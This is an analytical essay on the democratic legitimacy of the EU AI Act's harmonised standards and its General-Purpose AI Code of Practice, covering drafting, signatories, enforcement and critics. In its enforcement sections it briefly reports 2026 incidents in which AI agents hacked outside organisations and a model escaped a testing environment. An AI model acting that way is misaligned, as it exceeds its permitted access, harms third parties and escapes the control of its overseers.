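The Commission has already used its control at least once, over ISO/IEC 42001, a standard on how organisations should manage their use of AI. It comes from ISO and IEC, the global counterparts of CEN and CENELEC. An expert who sits on both the global and the European committee told the Corporate Europe Observatory that large American technology companies pushed hard for JTC 21 to adopt it as the AI Act's quality management standard. A Microsoft employee who had edited ISO/IEC 42001 also became JTC 21's editor for the subject.

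The companies had a respectable argument, since CEN and CENELEC have agreed to prioritise international work that meets European needs, and a firm that sells worldwide would rather follow one standard than two. But risk in ISO/IEC 42001 means risk to the organisation, while in the AI Act it means risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. The expert thought the ISO definition would have let companies weigh rights against profit.

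The Commission ruled the standard unsuitable. Members of JTC 21 had also objected, and they agreed to go through the text line by line and keep only what fitted European law. The result was the committee's own standard, EN 18286. According to the Observatory, the dispute delayed the start of work on EN 18286 by more than a year.

In February 2025 about a dozen Commission officials also reviewed all the other drafts and found problems, including with how detailed the requirements were. The Commission had relied on the consultancy Ernst & Young, which has staff on JTC 21, for some earlier standards, but it is using its own experts for AI.

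The Commission deserves credit for much of this, but ISO/IEC 42001 was a comparatively easy case because the answer was in the Act's text. Where the Act leaves a choice open, as it does on measures of bias, the officials have nothing to compare the draft with. Their checklist requires a standard to leave no room for arbitrary choices and to avoid interpreting the law. It is not obvious how a standard on bias could do both, since naming a measure arguably interprets the Act and naming none leaves the choice open.

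### What elected politicians can do

The European Parliament or a member state can formally object to a harmonised standard, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. The Commission counts this as a safeguard, and it does let politicians force public discussion of a question. However, the objection must be that the standard does not fully satisfy the requirements of the law. A majority in the Parliament that simply preferred another measure of fairness, where the Act permits both, would have no obvious basis for objecting. Its remaining option would be to amend the Act, which requires a proposal from the Commission and the agreement of the Council.

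Moravcsik found the number of hurdles that EU legislation must clear reassuring. Harmonised standards must also get through a public enquiry, a vote by the national bodies, the Commission's assessment and possible objections, but elected politicians control none of these steps.

Common specifications would move the drafting from a private committee to the European Commission, which the Parliament can question and dismiss. In February 2026 the Commission said it was not planning any for the AI Act, but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. *Common Specifications*, by the Swedish trade agency Kommerskollegium, explains that the Commission must either leave out international standards and diverge from the rest of the world, or reproduce them without payment and risk a copyright dispute. Common specifications also would not satisfy a strict critic, because no parliament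 votes on them either.

In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new law to replace Regulation 1025/2012, which governs the standards system. *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the proposal aims to cut the average time for writing a standard from six years to four. The Commission would set clearer deadlines and clarify when it may use common specifications, and other standards organisations could contribute. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026), written for the open-source group OpenForum Europe, also lists new transparency and inclusivity requirements and a Chief Standardisation Officer.

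Speed and openness may conflict here. One change The Brussels Times describes would let companies use interim outputs, produced before a standard is finished, to support their claims of compliance. The Commission's main reason for keeping drafts closed is that they have no legal effect. If interim texts acquire some legal effect, that reason becomes much weaker.

Small firms, which the proposal is partly meant to help, want a greater say. In SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), published on 3 December, three business organisations welcome the proposal's aims but call for stronger representation. The consumer group BEUC's *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) recommends more basic limits on what standards can decide. It wants the law to name subjects on which the EU may not rely on standards at all, such as the definition of fundamental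 rights, and legislators to write requirements precise enough to leave standards bodies little discretion. More transparency alone would not achieve this, since a committee can make a political choice in public. The Parliament and the Council have yet to agree on the new regulation and could add such limits to it.

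## Is the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI any more democratic?

The models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini fall under a separate part of the AI Act. Every provider of a general-purpose AI model must document it, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most powerful models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", must also assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. Most of the detail on how to do this is in the Code of Practice, which was written outside the standards committees, and little of it is in the Act itself.

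The Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose AI models. After ChatGPT appeared, the Parliament and the Council each drafted some, but neither suggested a code of practice. It entered the text during their closed negotiations. The idea seems to have come from an informal paper of November 2023 in which the French, German and Italian governments asked for "mandatory self-regulation". The Parliament and the Council then voted for Article 56, which provides for codes of practice, but they never voted on the Code itself.

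### How the AI Office organised the drafting

Under Article 56, the AI Office must "encourage and facilitate" the drafting of codes. The Office may invite model providers to participate, while civil society groups, academics and other companies "may support the process". A code should cover the Act's duties for general-purpose models, and the first was due by 2 May 2025. The article does not specify who should write a code, whether to publish drafts or what to do when participants disagree.

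The AI Office settled these questions itself. It invited applications in July 2024, ran a consultation that drew 427 responses, and held an opening session that nearly 1,000 people attended. Participants joined one or more of four working groups. One covered transparency and copyright, and the other three covered how to identify and assess systemic risk, how to reduce it by technical means, and how companies should organise themselves to manage it.

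The Office also appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs, who worked unpaid. Most came from computer science or AI governance, and a majority belonged to institutions outside the EU, such as Stanford and Oxford. They published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, took comments on each, and delivered the final text on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks late.

The working group chairs, not the participants, wrote the Code of Practice, with support from the AI Office. According to MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet*, each working group had about 300 members, who could answer polls during online meetings, send in questions and fill in a questionnaire after each draft. Ten people, chosen in advance, could speak at each meeting.

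Article 56 also lists the training data summary among the subjects for a code, but Commission officials wrote its template and consulted the participants on their preliminary ideas only once. Unlike the voluntary Code, the template binds every provider.

### What a signature does

A provider that signs the Code can show that it meets its duties by following it, but does not get the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation that postponed the high-risk duties, states that codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity", contrary to what several commentators, including MediaLaws, have written. The Commission can therefore still find that a signatory has broken the law.

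Companies nevertheless have good reasons to sign. A provider that doesn't must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, an analysis from early 2025, points out that the Commission takes commitments under a code into account when it sets fines. Gustavo Gil Gasiola, in Verfassungsblog's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), reports that the Commission also promised signatories an informal one-year grace period, in which the AI Office would treat those that fell short as acting in good faith.

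The original Article 56(6) let the Commission approve a code through an implementing act, a binding decision on how to apply a law, and give the code "a general validity within the Union". The Act did not define this phrase. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* compared it to a rule in German labour law that lets the state extend a collective agreement to employers that never signed it. On that reading, the Commission could have imposed a voluntary code on companies that had refused to sign it.

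The 2026 amendment removed this power. The legislators reasoned that codes have such limited legal effect that formal approval is not strictly necessary. That should reassure anyone who feared that the Code would become binding law without a parliamentary vote. But governments also lost a possible check, because a committee of national officials would have had to vote on an implementing act. The AI Office and the AI Board, where the member states sit, used to judge together whether a code was adequate. Under the amendment, the Commission decides and need only take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion. The Commission can still write common rules of its own if it finds a code inadequate.

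### Who signed, and what has happened since

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code's "over-reach" would throttle the development of advanced models in Europe. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list either.

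The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) explains that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to the market and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. These concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

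These requests are the best evidence so far of how voluntary the Code is. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, writes that the Office expects companies to have signed it or to be "complying with its three chapters another way" (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). If that is right, a company that rejects the Code must still measure itself against it. This is one lawyer's reading, and no court has tested it.

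In September, after AI agents had hacked outside organisations, a Commission spokesman said that the EU could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By mid-October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories of the Code (Euronews, 2026, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*). It is unclear whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes from a testing environment, and lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Code cannot settle this because it can only explain duties that the Act already imposes.

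### Complaints about the process

One of the most severe critiques, legal scholar Martin Ebers's *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), appeared after the third draft and described a process with "no structured rules, no transparency, and no democratic safeguards". Ebers argued that a regulation governs how CEN and CENELEC make standards, whereas the AI Office had only the vague wording of Article 56 to follow. In his view, a very short timetable and about 1,000 participants left little room for deliberation, and the people in charge of drafting often had no legal training or experience of standards.

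This criticism is partly overstated. The AI Office published every draft, and the chairs consulted a European Parliament working group on each one, so the Parliament did have input. Ebers is more accurate about the member states. The AI Board started work only after drafting had begun and mostly observed or gave advice, and the national authorities that would apply the Act were not yet operating.

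His strongest point is about rules. Participants had no right to a reply when the chairs rejected a comment, and the chairs could adopt a measure that most participants opposed, which they sometimes did. This may have protected the text from lobbying, since no group could block it, but it also made the outcome depend heavily on which chairs the AI Office had picked.

Other critics object to the balance of participants. The European Partnership for Democracy's *Democracy and Electoral Processes* puts civil society at only 11 per cent of participants and industry at nearly half. The group does not explain how it counted. The 11 per cent is close to the 9 per cent that Corporate Europe Observatory found in its sample of JTC 21, so an open invitation to take part does not seem to have raised civil society's share much.

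Model providers had more access to the drafting process than other participants. The AI Office invited them to dedicated workshops with the chairs, while everyone else had the plenary sessions and written comments. MediaLaws argues that this made the Code look like the work of the most powerful companies. It adds that the schedule favoured organisations with staff to spare over people such as a single parent who could not set aside whole working days to comment on drafts.

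The workshops were a reasonable way to find out whether a rule would work, but a poor way to decide how much protection the public should get. In their defence, Article 56 gives providers the bigger role, only providers have to obey the rules, and they know best how their models work. The chairs were also free to meet anyone else who asked. But the people who bear the risks of a model know things that its developer does not, and a small charity may not realise that it can ask for a meeting.

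### Which risks must a company assess?

The dispute about access matters because the Code goes well beyond paperwork. Its chapter on safety and security specifies which dangers companies must look for.

The Act defines systemic risk broadly. It includes a model's actual or foreseeable negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, if they can spread at scale. The Code describes the types of risk that providers should consider and then, as Gasiola explains, sets out a shorter list of risks that apply by default:

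- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, such as a model that helps someone make a weapon;
- loss of control over the model;
- cyber offences;
- harmful manipulation.

Large-scale discrimination is not on the shorter list, although non-discrimination is a fundamental right. A provider has to address discrimination under this chapter only if the provider identifies it as a systemic risk of its own model. The people who might be harmed if the provider wrongly rules out that risk have no part in the decision.

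Experts can defend the shorter list. A biological weapon could kill a great many people, and discrimination law already gives victims some protection after the event. In the 2026 incidents, AI agents also attacked outside organisations, which is close to two of the four risks on the list. But the list still ranks some harms above others. Almost everybody would lose from a new pathogen, so Majone's argument for leaving decisions to experts is fairly strong for that risk. Discrimination harms some groups much more than others, so a decision to give it less attention has identifiable losers. Follesdal and Hix would want such a decision open to contestation.

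The next step in the Code leaves even more to the provider. Once it has identified a systemic risk, it compares the risk with acceptance criteria it set in advance, and reduces the risk until the model meets them. Two providers could therefore set different limits for the same risk and both follow the procedure. The AI Office can challenge a limit it thinks too lax, but voters have no say in how much risk of catastrophe to accept in return for a better model. Veale raised the same problem with the standards for high-risk systems.

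During the drafting, even the AI Office was unsure that the Code should settle what counts as a systemic risk. In a note in the second draft, it said that the discussion of this term might fit better in its own guidelines. That would have moved the choice from independent experts to Commission officials, without giving an elected chamber any more say.

Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that some critics said the drafts weakened protection for users' fundamental rights. Ebers, by contrast, thought the third draft demanded more than the Act did. For example, it would have required providers to obtain an outside assessment of systemic risks before releasing a model, while the Act asks only for model evaluations that include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. He argued that a code should clarify the legislators'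 compromise and leave any new duties to them, not that outside assessment was a bad idea.

The chairs held to the principle of external evaluation in the final version, and Gasiola calls this a controversial part of the Code. They also kept a duty that Ebers had criticised in the copyright chapter, to take steps against models that produce infringing content. Other parts of the text became less demanding. The second draft contained "key performance indicators", which would have let outsiders measure whether a company kept its commitments, but the final version has none. The Commission accepted this because the rules were new and the companies varied in size, and it encouraged the companies to develop indicators later. The number of commitments also fell from eighteen in the third draft to twelve, although merging may explain some of the reduction.

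Leading members of the Parliament gave the final text qualified approval, calling it a compromise that kept core protections and noting the intense lobbying and time pressure. The European Partnership for Democracy was less satisfied. It welcomed the explicit mention of democratic processes, but found the wording too vague for a company to know what to do about threats to elections.

Readers often cannot tell whose objections led to which changes. They can compare the published drafts, and the third came with summaries of the changes. But the chairs signed a declaration that forbids them to disclose details of the drafting before July 2030 unless the AI Office agrees. This restriction conflicts with Majone's view that regulators should give reasons in public, since the chairs know the reasons for the changes best.

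### The case for the Code

Chatham House is much more positive, describing the process as transparent and inclusive and saying that it gave future decision-makers a "playbook for democratically making decisions about AI". It also calls on the AI Office to help the drafters publish a frank account of what went wrong, covering how to handle lobbying and which meetings to open to the public.

The Code's best claim is to output legitimacy, because it was ready in time. The AI Office and the chairs took about a year to produce it, and the Commission and the AI Board judged it adequate on 1 August 2025, the day before the duties began to apply. The standards for high-risk systems were late. But the Code may not make any model safer, and there is little evidence on this yet because enforcement is only a few months old.

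Defenders can also claim some input legitimacy, since the companies signed the Code and the member states endorsed it through the Board. The companies' consent counts for little, because the public has to live with these models too. The Board's endorsement is a better argument, because it offers the indirect control through national governments that Moravcsik finds reassuring. Yet the Board mostly observed the process, and the 2026 amendment has since reduced it to an advisory role. Consultation does not make up for this, because people who send in comments inform the drafters without authorising them to decide.

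The Code is more open than the standards. Anyone could read three successive drafts, the authors' names are on the cover, and the final text is free to download, whereas JTC 21 shows outsiders only one finished draft. But the standards process has legal rules, a guaranteed role for groups such as consumers and workers, and a formal vote, all of which the Code lacked. Schmidt's idea of throughput legitimacy includes both openness and procedural guarantees of this kind, so neither process fully satisfies it.

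Unlike a private committee, the Commission also answers to the Parliament, but one part of it, the AI Office, now has many roles. It chose the drafters, advised them on the law, supervises the companies and chairs the Signatory Taskforce, which the signatories set up to apply the Code consistently. The Taskforce's rules and members are public, but the people affected by the models have no seat on it.

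The Code can change much more easily than the Act, and it should be reviewed at least every two years. MediaLaws calls for open drafting of the next version and equal access for all interested parties. The AI Office could agree to this without a change in the law. It could also drop the public drafts and consult fewer people, because Article 56 does not require it to repeat what it did the first time.
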